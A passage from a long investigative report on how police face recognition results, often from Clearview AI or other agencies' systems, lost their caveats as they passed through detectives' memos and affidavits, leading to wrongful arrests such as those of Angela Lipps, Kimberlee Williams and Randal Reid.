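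Lipps sued the city of Fargo and Detective Lucas Heck in federal court on September 15, 2026, asking for $10 million and a jury trial. Her five claims include malicious prosecution and violation of her civil rights (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). By December 2, the city's lawyers had denied all her allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent her from bringing it again (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

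The charges against Lipps were dismissed without prejudice, so prosecutors could refile them. Fargo's interim police chief, Travis Stefonowicz, has conceded that the initial investigation "could have been more complete", but the department has not cleared Lipps.

### What each handoff lost

The Florida and North Dakota detectives were missing different things.

| | Jacksonville to Jacksonville Beach | West Fargo to Fargo |
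|---|---|---|
| How the sender described the result | "93% match on facial features", according to O'Connell's notes | "Potential suspect with similar features", according to West Fargo's later statement |
| Searched image | O'Connell had supplied it, but the reply allegedly did not mention its poor quality | Detectives thought the search had included surveillance photos |
| System | O'Connell's notes call it "a facial recognition program" | Commanders did not know that West Fargo had one |
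| Other candidates | Allegedly not sent | Not mentioned in either department's public account |

O'Connell had a result for the right image but too little information to judge how strong it was. The candidate list, the other scores and a note about the picture's quality would all have helped him. Fargo's detectives had a result for a different image, the photo on the ID. Its score or rank would have helped them judge who was pictured on the ID, but not who was in the bank.

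The ACLU argues that Dillon's arrest would not have happened without the words "93% match". The phrase probably made O'Connell more confident, and it gave the judge a precise-looking number. But if West Fargo's original message was as careful as its later statement, cautious wording did not prevent Lipps's arrest. A name and a photo may be enough to persuade a detective who compares the faces, because the software is built to find people who look alike.

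O'Connell's gaps were also easier to notice. An officer who receives one name and a percentage can ask who else was on the list. Fargo's detectives had less reason to ask which photo West Fargo had searched, because they thought they knew. West Fargo could have prevented this misunderstanding by attaching the photo to its reply and labeling it as the one from the ID.

Fargo responded by banning its officers from using other police departments' face search systems and allowing only state and federal ones. Zibolski said of West Fargo's system, "We don't know how it's run or how it's overseen." The ban addresses that concern, but a state examiner who received only the ID photo would also have searched for the wrong face.

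## Searches with Clearview and other tools outside a department's control

Fargo's commanders banned the use of other departments' systems once they learned that West Fargo had one. Police chiefs can also be unaware of searches by their own officers. An officer might use a free trial of a commercial tool, get a contact at another agency to search a photo, or accept a name from a company's investigator. Any of these can bring a name into a case without leaving a record of the search in the department's files. Many of the known examples involve Clearview AI, because an officer needs only an account and a photo to use it.

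### What a Clearview user sees

A state system like Michigan's searches mug shots and license photos, so every candidate has a name on file. Clearview searches photos copied from the web, and some of its candidates come without a name. In a 2020 letter to members of Congress, the company's lawyers, Tor Ekeland Law, wrote that the results screen shows photos labeled with the addresses of the web pages they came from, and that the user can tap a photo to open its page. The lawyers called this "the extent of what a user sees" and said it was up to the investigator to follow the links and work out who the person was.

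An investigator using Clearview has to check both that the face on the web page is the one in the probe image and that the name they find belongs to that face. A caption can be wrong, and a group photo can come with several names. The web page can also help by showing where the person lived or what they looked like in a particular year.

If the lawyers' description still holds, users see no similarity score, although the software calculates one. This would keep detectives from passing on a misleading figure like the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case, but they would have to judge by eye how strong a result is.

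Clearview's gallery is far larger than any state's, with more than 70 billion images according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* page. It is therefore more likely than a mug shot collection to include the person police want, but it also holds many more lookalikes. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 70 billion photos would return about 70,000 wrong ones, compared with 38 in Florida's FACES system.

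Clearview AI's *Code of Conduct* describes search results as "indicative and not definitive" and requires users to investigate further to verify them. The company's *Clearview FAQ* repeats this when addressing whether police can treat a result as a positive identification or use it in court. Its *User Agreement* allows officers to search only for purposes their employer has authorized. Customers still have to accept a code of conduct, and an order form in *Notice of Intent* (2026), a packet of purchase documents from August, applies the company's terms to both free trials and paid subscriptions.

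BuzzFeed News found in 2021 that Clearview had promoted its software to officers as "100% accurate across all demographic groups". An officer who had read that claim could easily take the warning in the code of conduct as legal boilerplate.

Clearview's lawyers also told Congress that matches between two photos are "easily checked for accuracy with the naked eye", unlike DNA or fingerprints. Passport officers' error rates suggest that this check is not easy, even with photos clearer than most surveillance stills.

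Software may eventually do some of the checking. Biometric Update reported in August 2026 that Clearview had built an experimental AI tool that could extend a face search into broader automated research. A detective who received the results would have to ask whether a person or the software had connected the face to the name.

### Free trials and personal accounts

BuzzFeed News based its investigation on an unnamed source's data about Clearview searches from 2018 to February 2020. The data listed employees of 1,803 public agencies, who had run almost 340,000 searches. Reporters contacted every agency and collected tens of thousands of pages of public records. They dropped entries they could not link to a real public body, according to ID Tech's *Searchable list documents US government agencies that have used Clearview AI*.

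Of the agencies on the list, 337 confirmed that their employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not reply. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed that the data were authentic. The number of searches is a poor measure of how much the software was used in criminal cases, because it includes trade show demonstrations and officers looking up their colleagues. The company had encouraged officers to try the app on friends and family.

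At the time, anyone with a police or government email address could get a free trial, usually with unlimited searches for 30 days. Clearview told police in Lakeland, Florida, that there were "no strings attached." Officials at 34 agencies told BuzzFeed News that they had found employees using the software without approval. Officials at 69 agencies first denied that their employees had used Clearview, then checked and found that they had, which is more worrying for anyone trying to trace a result.

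Police in Chula Vista, California, had denied using Clearview, and Captain Eric Thunberg had said that officers "can't sign up for something like that on their own". A few had done so, and had used the app to investigate threats against schools. "Absent of your inquiry, we never would have known about it," Thunberg told reporters. Police in Tacoma, Washington, had also denied using Clearview, but one officer there had run nearly 800 searches in a year. The officer knew of no resulting arrests. Commanders in Vallejo, California, learned from a reporter's call that their officers had used Clearview, according to Open Vallejo's *Vallejo police secretly tested dystopian facial recognition tool* (2021).

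These officials may have believed what they said, but a department that sincerely denies using face recognition would presumably tell a prosecutor or defense lawyer the same thing.

Police in Alameda, California, kept using Clearview after the city banned face recognition in December 2019. The Los Angeles Police Department banned commercial face recognition after finding that more than 25 of its officers had run a total of about 475 unauthorized searches.

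Clearview tightened its rules after March 2020. New trials needed a superior's approval and an administrator to monitor use, and by spring 2021 the company said officers had to enter a case number before each search. These checks should make it harder for an officer to use the app in secret. The BuzzFeed data end before the changes, so they can't show how well the checks have worked.

### The fire marshal and the New York detective

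An officer without access to a tool can get results from someone who has it, often through routine cooperation. The Illinois secretary of state's office told BuzzFeed News that it had used Clearview "to assist other law enforcement agencies", and the data show nearly 8,900 searches by the office. Such cooperation is less routine when the officer's own department prohibits the search.

The New York Police Department (NYPD) lets officers compare a probe image only with arrest and parole photos, unless a senior official approves a wider search in a specific case. In April 2024 its detectives were looking for a pro-Palestinian protester accused of throwing an object at a student at Columbia University. Their own face search failed to identify him, so they posted his picture on Instagram and elsewhere online.

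A fire marshal with access to Clearview then searched for the picture. The city's fire department had used Clearview since December 2022 and paid for it with federal homeland security grants, according to Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025). In her June 2025 ruling, Judge Valentina Morales quoted the emails that followed (FindLaw, *The People of the State of New York, v. Zuhdi A*).

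At 3:46 p.m. on June 3, the marshal wrote to a detective, "I ran it through our facial and it came back to this guy". He said the young man had graduated from Ossining High School in 2022, but he couldn't find a name. He attached screenshots that paired the wanted picture with photos of a red-haired youth in a graduation gown and a red-haired youth in a tuxedo. In the background were a blurred grid of red-haired young men and the words "335 results". Morales noted that the marshal didn't explain in the email or the screenshots why he had chosen this young man.

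At 5:20 p.m. the detective in charge of the case replied that he was "watching the graduation now". Half an hour later the marshal sent him links to the Clearview results and to photos from a school play and the senior prom. The marshal offered to get a driver's license photo if the detective could find a name. Within a minute the detective sent a name, presumably found through the graduation, with a date of birth and license number, and the marshal answered, "Bingo".

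The name was Zuhdi Ahmed, and the marshal supplied his license photo, which the police could not normally have obtained without a court's permission. Police altered the length of Ahmed's neck in the photo and put the photo in a lineup, and the student picked him out. Prosecutors could not adequately explain the alteration and had no other evidence connecting Ahmed to the incident.

The detective had better information than many others in his position. He knew which image the marshal had searched, could see that there were hundreds of results and had a link to them. But this information took four months to reach prosecutors. They learned that the fire department was involved only when Ahmed's lawyers prompted them to ask the detective, who had the emails all along.

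It is still unclear whether the police asked for the search. Prosecutors said the marshal had acted on his own after seeing either a public wanted notice or an internal police alert. Amsterdam News reported that a detective had asked him. Morales pointed out that the two men had already spoken by phone before the first email, and that the marshal later told the detective not to hesitate to "reach out again". She thought this suggested a request but did not decide the question.

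The fire department eventually produced a seven-page Clearview report showing 24 photos from the marshal's search. Someone had generated the report five months after the search, and it gave no explanation of how the 24 had been chosen from the hundreds of results. So Clearview's records of a search can survive, but they don't show what the person who ran it was thinking.

Morales wrote that the investigation "clearly" broke the NYPD's policy, but she dismissed the case because prosecutors had taken 187 days to prepare it when the law allowed 183. She did not rule on whether the Clearview search had identified the right man. Her more lasting point may be that the marshal had acted as a police officer, which made prosecutors responsible for obtaining his records. New Jersey's appeals court had reasoned similarly about the New York police's search for Francisco Arteaga.

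### One unit's result under another unit's name

A result can also lose its source inside a single department. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from public defenders to the NYPD's inspector general, describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in a public lewdness case. The detective sent surveillance video to the NYPD's Facial Identification Section and recorded that the section found no match. A few hours later, she filed another report describing a possible match from the same section.

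According to Legal Aid, police records show that the second result came from a different team, the Special Activities Unit in the Intelligence Division. If Legal Aid is right, the Facial Identification Section found nobody, and the other unit, possibly using different photos or software, found Trevis Williams. Anyone relying on the detective's reports would think that the Facial Identification Section had searched again and found someone. Legal Aid doesn't know how the second unit searched, but suspects that it sometimes uses photos from a regional drug enforcement database.

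Police put Trevis Williams's picture in a lineup and the victim chose it, although he was much taller than the man she had described. He spent two days in jail before the case collapsed. An NYPD spokesperson told Amsterdam News that officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" face recognition. Because the victim picked Williams from a lineup, the department can say it followed that rule in his case.

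### A bank's tip about Kimberlee Williams

Corporate investigators send suspects' names as well as footage to the police. In December 2019 a woman used forged checks to withdraw about $17,000 at a SunTrust bank branch in Potomac, Maryland. Sean Adams, a fraud investigator for the bank, posted her picture on CrimeDex, an online network where police and corporate investigators share bulletins. Someone replied with the name Kimberlee Williams.

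Nobody has publicly identified that person. CrimeDex's founder, James Hudson, said that the network does not run face searches itself but that another user could have run one and sent Adams the result, according to The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report. It is also unclear whether Clearview or one of many other tools produced the name.

Williams lived in Oklahoma, had been convicted there of writing bad checks and had never been to Maryland. Adams nevertheless gave her name to police in three Maryland counties, where an impostor had made similar withdrawals. The ACLU (2026) quoted his memos and the police documents in a letter to Montgomery County's police chief, and wrote separately to the police chiefs in the other two counties.

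| Writer | Reader | How the writer explained Williams's name |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, March 3, 2020 | Montgomery County police | A reply to his alert "suggested, using facial recognition software, Kimberlee Williams as the suspect" |
| Adams, March 13, 2020 | Anne Arundel and Prince George's County police | She "was recognized" and was "a suspect in previous Truist Bank case" |
| Detective Adami, Montgomery County | Court official deciding on charges | "The bank investigator developed Williams as the suspect" |
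| Detective Mays, Anne Arundel County | Court official deciding on charges | "The impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams" |
| Detective Southan, Prince George's County | Court official deciding on charges | She "was recognized from earlier ID Thefts the bank suffered" |

In his first memo, Adams mentioned face recognition and wrote that a comparison of Williams's arrest photos with the bank's stills had "resulted in the identification of Williams". He left face recognition out of his second memo, ten days later. He did not say who had compared the photos or how, which image had been used in the face recognition search, or how many other candidates there were.

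The detectives' wording was even further removed from the search. "Developed" suggests that the bank had done its own investigation. Southan's sentence is the most misleading, because it sounds as though bank staff already knew Williams as a thief. He may have honestly read Adams's memo that way.

On April 20, Detective Brandon Mengedoht of Montgomery County wrote that he was "unsure how" the bank had identified Williams and that police would need "a separate verification". He sent copies to Mays and to a Prince George's sergeant. In its letter to Anne Arundel County, the ACLU (2026) criticizes Mays for not acting on this warning, but the letter's citations date her statement of charges to April 8, before Mengedoht raised his doubts. She could still have gone back to the bank or told the court what she had learned.

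Each detective's verification consisted of comparing photos of Williams with the bank's pictures. Two of them also cited her record of check fraud, but the same records showed ties to Oklahoma and Ohio and none to Maryland, which was reason for doubt. According to the ACLU, the bank had told police about a fraudulent check made out to someone unconnected to the accounts, and there is no sign that anyone looked into that name.

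In 2021, a Montgomery County officer looked at the woman and told her, "It's very obvious it's you." Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, later compared the photos for The Washington Post. He saw differences in the noses, eyes and moles and said, "These are very clearly different people." But he already knew that the case had failed, which makes such differences easier to see.

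### How one tip became three cases

On June 23, 2021, Williams went with her daughter to deliver a food order to an Army base in Oklahoma. Guards checked their IDs and found the Maryland warrants. She spent 23 days in an Oklahoma jail before an officer flew her to Montgomery County, where prosecutors dropped their case in October. The other two counties still had charges pending, so she stayed in jail another two months. In all, she faced 16 charges, 12 of them felonies.

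By June 2021, police in three counties had each investigated a fraud and named the same woman, but all three investigations had started from one reply to one CrimeDex alert. To someone looking at her record then, the case would have seemed strong, because the investigations looked independent and she had a history of similar crimes.

The duplication began when Adams told Anne Arundel and Prince George's police, in his second memo, that Williams was already a suspect in another bank case. She was a suspect there only because he had reported her ten days earlier, based on the same search, so his first accusation became evidence for the next. According to the ACLU's letter to Prince George's County (2026), Southan then cited the bank's earlier cases as the reason for recognizing her.

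Counting one identification three times can greatly overstate the chance that a suspect is guilty. As a made-up example, suppose the odds that Williams was the impostor were 1 to 100 before any identification, and that each independent identification multiplies those odds by ten. Three independent identifications would raise the odds to 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance of guilt. One identification copied three times would raise them only to 1 to 10, or about 9%.

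The detectives' findings still depended on the software's search, even though they made their own comparisons. If the same impostor visited all the branches, those comparisons only repeated the resemblance that the software had found, as Katherine Johnston's choice did in Detroit.

Results from companies have led to at least one other wrongful arrest. The ACLU's letters cite a Nevada case in which a Reno officer arrested the wrong man after relying on a casino's face recognition system. Because the source was known, someone could ask the casino about its system. In the Maryland cases, police would first have had to find out who had answered the alert.

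### What disappears when nobody admits to a search

Robert Williams's lawyers could use Michigan's records of the search to show how weak the result had been, while Kimberlee Williams's lawyers had little more than a bank's memo.

An informal search, such as one requested by email, has no request form and may have no second reviewer. On CrimeDex, the only person who compared the faces before Adams received the name might have had no training. If the reply named Williams alone, even Adams couldn't have told police how many other people the software had returned.

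The list of results may still exist, because Clearview AI says its system keeps searches indefinitely unless an administrator deletes them or sets it to purge them after 30 days. But the records are in the account of whoever ran the search. Ahmed's lawyers knew the fire department had run it, and they still got only 24 photos after months of asking. In July 2025 the Legal Aid Society (2025) sued the fire department for records of its face recognition use.

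Banning a tool can give detectives another reason to hide its use. If department policy forbids Clearview searches, a detective who writes "possible match from Clearview" is reporting a possible breach of that policy, perhaps his own. He can avoid disclosing it by writing that a colleague "recognized" the suspect, but then readers are not warned that the name came from a software search.

There is no direct evidence that any of the detectives described here left out a search for that reason. The explanation doesn't fit the Maryland case well, because none of the three departments had a face recognition policy in 2020, so Adami would not have been admitting to a breach by mentioning the bank's search. He has not explained why he left it out. A detective can copy a vague phrase from someone else's memo without intending to conceal anything.

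### The case for using outside searches

Police have always taken tips from people whose methods they couldn't inspect. They can reasonably argue that a name from a face search is no different, as long as they really corroborate it and the court official who reviews the charges knows what kind of tip it was. The Anne Arundel police told The Banner that they investigate and corroborate "any outside tips and leads" before applying for charges, and pointed out to The Washington Post that an independent court official reviews each application. In Williams's case, however, the police didn't really corroborate the name, and the official didn't know what kind of tip it was.

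A company's investigator can also see things that police can't. Adams could compare withdrawals at branches in three counties, where police departments might not have connected the withdrawals for months. The comparison was useful, and he may have been right that one impostor was responsible, even though he misidentified her.

Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, told BuzzFeed News that the software had helped thousands of agencies solve crimes including murder, fraud and child exploitation. He gave no specific examples, but federal immigration officials and police in Wisconsin and North Carolina told the reporters that they had used it in child exploitation cases. In such cases the offender or victim may not be in any police gallery. Even Ahmed's case shows why police use Clearview, since the NYPD's search of arrest and parole photos had turned up nobody. Ton-That also compared Clearview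 to a search engine for public information, which is a defense of collecting the photos but has little bearing on whether a detective should disclose how he used them.

The ACLU wants the Maryland departments to prohibit officers from relying on searches by outside organizations. Montgomery County's current policy regulates searches by its own staff but does not cover results from others. Maryland's 2024 law bars police from using a face search as the sole basis for probable cause but doesn't specify what further investigation they must do.

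Charles Sydnor, the state senator who led work on the law, told The Banner he was open to changing it but wondered why the police had done nothing to verify the name. "It's also police work," he said, and asked how that could be fixed.

A ban would have kept Kimberlee Williams's name out of all three investigations if the detectives had known where it came from, but only Montgomery County's police had been told. A ban would also deprive police of some good leads, and it could give an officer who wanted to use one anyway a reason to describe it as something else. Michael King, a computer scientist who studies face recognition and considers it invaluable, told The Washington Post that officers should actively look for evidence that the person is not the right suspect. In Williams's case, her public Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the withdrawals.

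## What prosecutors, judges and arresting officers are told

Once a detective decides to arrest someone or search their home, the detective has to describe the face search result in writing for prosecutors, judges and arresting officers. None of them were present when the face search ran, and the detective chooses what they learn about it.

Some detectives mention the search but make the result sound stronger than it was. Bussa wrote that face recognition "came back with a hit" for Robert Williams, and O'Connell told a judge about a "93% match" for Robert Dillon. Others refer to the search only vaguely, for example as "a credible source". Still others leave it out, as police in St. Louis did when they wrote in a charging complaint only that Christopher Gatlin "has been identified". Even officers on the same case can differ in what they disclose. Tapia and Lyszyk both applied for warrants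 against Nijeer Parks, but only Tapia mentioned face recognition.

An overstated result can badly mislead a judge, but a judge who sees the words "facial recognition" can at least ask who else the software returned, and one who reads about a "credible source" can ask who that is. "Has been identified" gives a judge the least reason to ask anything, because police could write the same words about a suspect the victim has known for years.

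### What The Washington Post found in police records

The best evidence of how common these wordings are comes from two investigations by The Washington Post. In October 2024 the newspaper reported that police departments in 15 states had given it records of their use of face recognition in more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years. Its reporters read the arrest reports, interviewed people who had been arrested, and concluded that the authorities "routinely failed to inform defendants about their use of the software". The ACLU quotes this passage in its brief in the Cleveland case.

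The second investigation, in January 2025, found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any evidence independent of the software's result. Most of those departments were breaking their own rules.

One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". In another, an officer wrote that police had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. The "100%" could be a similarity score copied from a screen, like Dillon's 93%, or the officer's own opinion of the likeness, and a prosecutor reading the report could not tell which.

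These findings can't give a national rate because they cover only departments that keep records and released them. Departments without records may well be less careful about what they write, in which case the problem is worse nationally than in the departments covered here.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people in four cases after a face search, without independent corroboration. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the Post published its report. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, said he trusted officers' judgment: "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods."

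Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective from the same department, and in November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech. Meredith doubted the warrant because the detective had said so little about how he arrived at Osorio's name.

### The lineup video in St. Louis

A prosecutor may also receive supporting evidence without its caveats. In Gatlin's case, that evidence was that the victim, a security guard named Michael Feldman, had picked him from a photo lineup. Feldman had a brain injury from the attack and told the officers he remembered very little.

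Officers showed Feldman photos of six men. According to the Post, he narrowed them down to Gatlin and one other man, then put Gatlin's photo on the discard pile and said of the other, "I want to say it's him." The officers did not immediately accept that. Feldman then brought Gatlin's photo back, saying he wasn't sure which of the two it was. Detective Matthew Welle encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin, and Welle told him to circle the photo and sign his name.

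His choice was the only evidence police had when they filed the complaint six days later. A body camera recorded the whole session, and the police report sent to both prosecutors and defense lawyers mentioned the recording. But the prosecutor's office says its attorney first learned of the video months after the arrest, when an officer brought it up in a deposition. The judge watched it at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately ruled that the identification could not be used. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following month.

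The prosecutor had a document that mentioned the video, so the police had not formally concealed it. But the prosecutor also had a signed photo that seemed to make watching the video unnecessary.

### Randal Quran Reid and the "credible source"

Thieves stole thousands of dollars' worth of designer purses from a consignment shop in Metairie, Louisiana. Andrew Bartholomew, a detective with the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office, used Clearview AI to search for a man in the surveillance footage, and the software returned Randal Quran Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana. Bartholomew attributed the identification to "a credible source" in his affidavit and did not mention the software, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

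Police often use such phrases for informants, so a judge would probably have pictured a person who knew Reid or had heard something about the theft. The word "credible" also implied that someone had assessed the source and found it reliable. Bartholomew had no independent evidence that it was reliable. Phone records later showed that Reid was in Georgia at the time.

The sheriff's office had also cited "a credible source" to obtain warrants against two people from New Orleans over the same theft, and it later recalled those warrants too. The same judge signed all the warrants, and none of the affidavits mentioned face recognition. It is unclear whether a face search had also produced the other two names, and the judge could not have known either.

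A detective in Baton Rouge then relied on Bartholomew's identification to get a second warrant against Reid, over the theft of more than $10,000 worth of Chanel and Louis Vuitton goods. As with Kimberlee Williams in Maryland, one search supported accusations by more than one agency. The Baton Rouge detective may not have known that the identification came from software.

Police stopped Reid's car outside Atlanta the day after Thanksgiving in 2022 and told him about a warrant from Jefferson Parish. "I said, 'What is Jefferson Parish?'" he recalled. He spent six days in jail. His Louisiana lawyer, Tommy Calogero, told the sheriff's office about physical differences between Reid and the man in the footage, and the office withdrew the warrants. Anyone with the footage and a good photo of Reid could have made that comparison before his arrest.

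In January 2023 Jack Russo, deputy chief of the sheriff's office, wrote to commanders that face recognition was only a way to generate leads and that an arrest needed further evidence. Biometric Update describes the memo as dealing with what officers should investigate, so an officer could follow it and still write "a credible source" in an affidavit. In May 2025 Reid accepted $200,000 from the office, which did not admit fault.

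### What a Cleveland judge read about Qeyeon Tolbert

Reid's case shows how misleading two words can be, but it doesn't show what the search report contained. In the murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert, his lawyer attached both the detective's affidavit and the Clearview report behind it to *Defendant Tolbert's Motion to Suppress Search Warrant and All Evidence Collected* (Fallon, 2024). Tolbert may be the man police were looking for, and no court has decided whether he is guilty. The dispute is over what the detective told the judge who signed the search warrant.

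On February 14, 2024, a city camera recorded a man shooting Blake Story twice in the back on East 152nd Street in Cleveland. The gunman seemed to come from a building at number 403 and go back toward it. Six days later, detectives watching live video saw a man with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave that area and go to a store. They collected the store's footage and sent stills to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center. An employee there ran a Clearview search that day and prepared a report for the Cleveland police.

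Someone forwarded the center's email to Detective Michael Legg, who swore his affidavit the same day. The affidavit's crucial sentence is in paragraph 20 of 24. The table compares that sentence with what the police had.

| What the police had | What Legg wrote |
|---|---|
| A Clearview face search | "utilizing the Fusion center" |
| A "likely match" with "similar facial features" | "they received an identification" |
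| At least eight photos, showing more than one person | One "unidentified male suspect" |
| Stills from a store, taken six days after the killing | "the recovered surveillance video" |
| A warning to treat results as "investigative leads" | Nothing |

The phrase "recovered surveillance video" matters almost as much as "identification", because a hurried reader could take it to mean the video of the shooting. The two paragraphs before it describe the store's footage, so a careful reader could work out which video Legg meant. The face search could at best name the man in the store. The evidence that he was also the gunman was his build, hair, clothes and walk, and where he had come from.

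Legg also left out information that would have strengthened the affidavit. He later testified that detectives had compared the stills with other pictures of Tolbert. That comparison partly repeated the software's work, but the judge could have weighed it if the affidavit had mentioned it. Legg wrote only that the man had used the front entrance of a three-story building with several apartments. A police report dated the day after the affidavit records that this entrance opens directly into Apartment 1, where police believed Tolbert lived.

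Tolbert's lawyers say other omissions hurt him. They argued at a hearing that video from the night of the killing showed the suspect going in and out of number 363, not 403, and that a state police database did not list Apartment 1 as Tolbert's parole address.

The affidavit contains mistakes unrelated to face recognition. Legg wrote in one paragraph that the gunman ran north and in the next that he ran south. He also referred to interviews held after police had sealed the premises in November 2022, 15 months before Story's death, which looks like text left over from another case. The judge signed the warrant the same day. A busy judge can easily miss such errors, and a judge who misses them is unlikely to ask about a face recognition search that the affidavit doesn't mention.

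Clearview's own warning may have encouraged the omission. On each page of the report, Clearview advises police to treat results as leads and verify them. It also labels the information "for internal use only" and says the results are not "permitted to be used as admissible evidence" or in "any court filing". A detective could take this to mean that he should leave Clearview out of an affidavit, even if he relied on the name it gave him. It is unclear whether Legg read it that way.

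### The rulings in Tolbert's case

Police searched the apartment on February 21 and found a 9 mm pistol, a black Adidas tracksuit and several phones. They arrested Tolbert there, and a grand jury indicted him on 13 counts, including aggravated murder.

In January 2025 Judge Richard McMonagle excluded everything police had found. He compared the face search result to a tip from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. He also said he didn't know how much the judge who signed the warrant had known about the fusion center. McMonagle said it "would throw up a red flag" if Legg had written that the information was "admittedly unreliable".

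"Unreliable" overstates the warning, which is only that investigators must verify the result. But his comparison with an anonymous tip is useful, because a judge needs to know that a tip is anonymous even when it may well be true.

Prosecutors appealed within days and said the ruling had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge", according to The Record. An appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2025. Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, wrote that McMonagle had never decided whether Legg had made a false statement deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of the affidavit would have been enough without that statement. She also wanted a finding on whether Legg had presented his own inference as a fact. The appeals court sent the case back for those decisions and did not endorse the affidavit.

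The trial court excluded the evidence a second time, and the state appealed again. That appeal was pending in April 2026, when the ACLU and other groups filed a brief supporting Tolbert. The state argues that the sentence about the fusion center had "no bearing on probable cause to search" the apartment, because police had seen the man use a door that leads only there. The ACLU replies that Legg never told the judge where the door led, so the sentence was the only link between the suspect and Apartment 1.

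The ACLU compares Legg's wording to that of a Pennsylvania officer who wrote that a witness had "recognized" a suspect from a photo. The witness had actually said the suspect looked "an awful lot like" the man he saw throw a punch. A federal judge found the officer's version misleading, and an appeals court upheld the decision. Police were turning tentative answers into firm ones long before they had face recognition. But a witness can testify to what he really said, whereas a candidate list helps only if someone keeps it and hands it over.

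### How an approval starts to look like a check

A judge who has only the affidavit can decide only whether the facts in it are enough for a warrant. In the US Supreme Court's words, which Calabrese quotes, the judge considers "all the circumstances set forth in the affidavit before him". The judge's signature therefore doesn't confirm that police have the right person. Prosecutors and a judge had dealt with the case against Angela Lipps before her arrest, but their involvement doesn't by itself show that either had tested the identification.

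A judge's signature on a warrant may add little evidence that the candidate is the culprit. Suppose the affidavit would read exactly the same whether the candidate was the culprit or a lookalike. The judge would then be equally likely to sign in either case. The likelihood ratio, which compares those two probabilities, would be 1, so the signature would be no evidence of identity. Approval from more reviewers who read the same affidavit would add no evidence either.

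A review of the affidavit can help test the identification when the affidavit includes facts that would probably have been different if the police had the wrong man. In Dillon's case, O'Connell allegedly left out two such facts, the license plate search and the manager's remark about a regular customer.

Judges are also supposed to consider the "veracity" and "basis of knowledge" of people who supply secondhand information. Bartholomew told the judge that his source was credible, and Legg named an official-sounding office, but neither explained how the source knew who the man was. For a face search, an honest explanation would have been that software found a resemblance and a person agreed with it.

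Each office can assume that another has done the checking. Kelly, the Kentucky prosecutor, trusts his officers. The Jacksonville Beach police pointed to review by prosecutors, and the Anne Arundel police to review by a court official. Any of these reviews could catch a weak case, but a reviewer who doesn't know that the suspect came from a list of lookalikes has no reason to ask about the others on the list.

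Judges who later review a warrant rely on the same affidavit. They must give weight to the decision of the judge who signed the warrant, and they presume that the affidavit is valid. To get a hearing on whether it was false, a defendant must first make what the Supreme Court calls a "substantial preliminary showing". Tolbert could do this because prosecutors had given his lawyers the Clearview report. A defendant who sees only the words "a credible source" may not know there is anything to challenge, so the affidavits that reveal least can be the hardest to contest.

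### Officers who have only the warrant

Whoever makes the arrest usually does not receive even the shortened account of the investigation. The ACLU's list of wrongful arrests includes at least four people who lived in a different state from the police who wanted them: Reid, Lipps, Kimberlee Williams and Jalil Richardson. In each case, the people who made the arrest had played no part in the face search.

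An arresting officer can check whether the person in front of them is the person named in the warrant. The officers correctly identified Randal Reid, whom Jefferson Parish wanted, and Angela Lipps, whom Fargo wanted. But they couldn't check the more important point, whether Reid and Lipps were the people in the surveillance footage, because they didn't have the footage.

The arresting officers had information that the investigators lacked. They could see the suspect's height, build and skin in person, and hear where the suspect lived and worked. Reid's lawyer, Gary Andrews, said that body camera footage of the arrest clearly supported his client's claim to know nothing about the crimes. The detective in Louisiana could have compared that footage with the shop's video, but a warrant requires the arresting officers to send back only the prisoner.

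An officer at the roadside can't reasonably be expected to ignore a valid warrant because the driver denies everything, since guilty people do that too. The officers who arrested Gatlin seem to have known a little more about the case, because he recalls them asking whether he had a metro train card in his wallet. He says that when he told them no, they looked at each other and one took out the handcuffs. Not having a card was weak evidence that he didn't use the train, but an arrest was the wrong time for anyone to weigh it.

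### Willie Lynch and the list he could not see

The defense often gets its first real chance to examine the evidence behind a warrant after charges are filed. Fallon told News 5 Cleveland that he found the disclaimer "when I got the results finally from the prosecutor's office". He could then question Legg about the other photos in the report. But the photocopy in the court file was so poor that the ACLU had trouble judging the quality of the image the center had searched.

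Sometimes prosecutors cannot disclose the list of possible matches because the analyst did not keep it. In 2020 an analyst in Hennepin County, Minnesota, searched for a man seen carrying a television out of a clinic in St. Paul. The software returned 20 booking photos. She ruled out several people by eye, decided that Gerald Archambault was possibly the man, and passed on his name as a potential lead. She did not keep the results, according to a 2024 order by Judge Andrew Gordon that the ACLU attached to its brief. Gordon barred the face recognition evidence from the trial because he found that the software and the analyst's process did not reliably produce accurate results. He let the case continue because a separate tip had also named Archambault.

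In 2015, detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, investigating a $50 sale of crack cocaine ran a poor-quality photo of the seller through the state's FACES system. According to the ACLU, the analyst told officers that Willie Allen Lynch was the likely perpetrator, even though the algorithm's confidence in the result was low.

That message gave the analyst's opinion in place of the uncertainty of the system's result. It also included Lynch's criminal record, which may have made him seem a more plausible drug dealer but had no bearing on whether he was the man in the photo. Readers could not easily tell whether the likeness or the record had persuaded the analyst.

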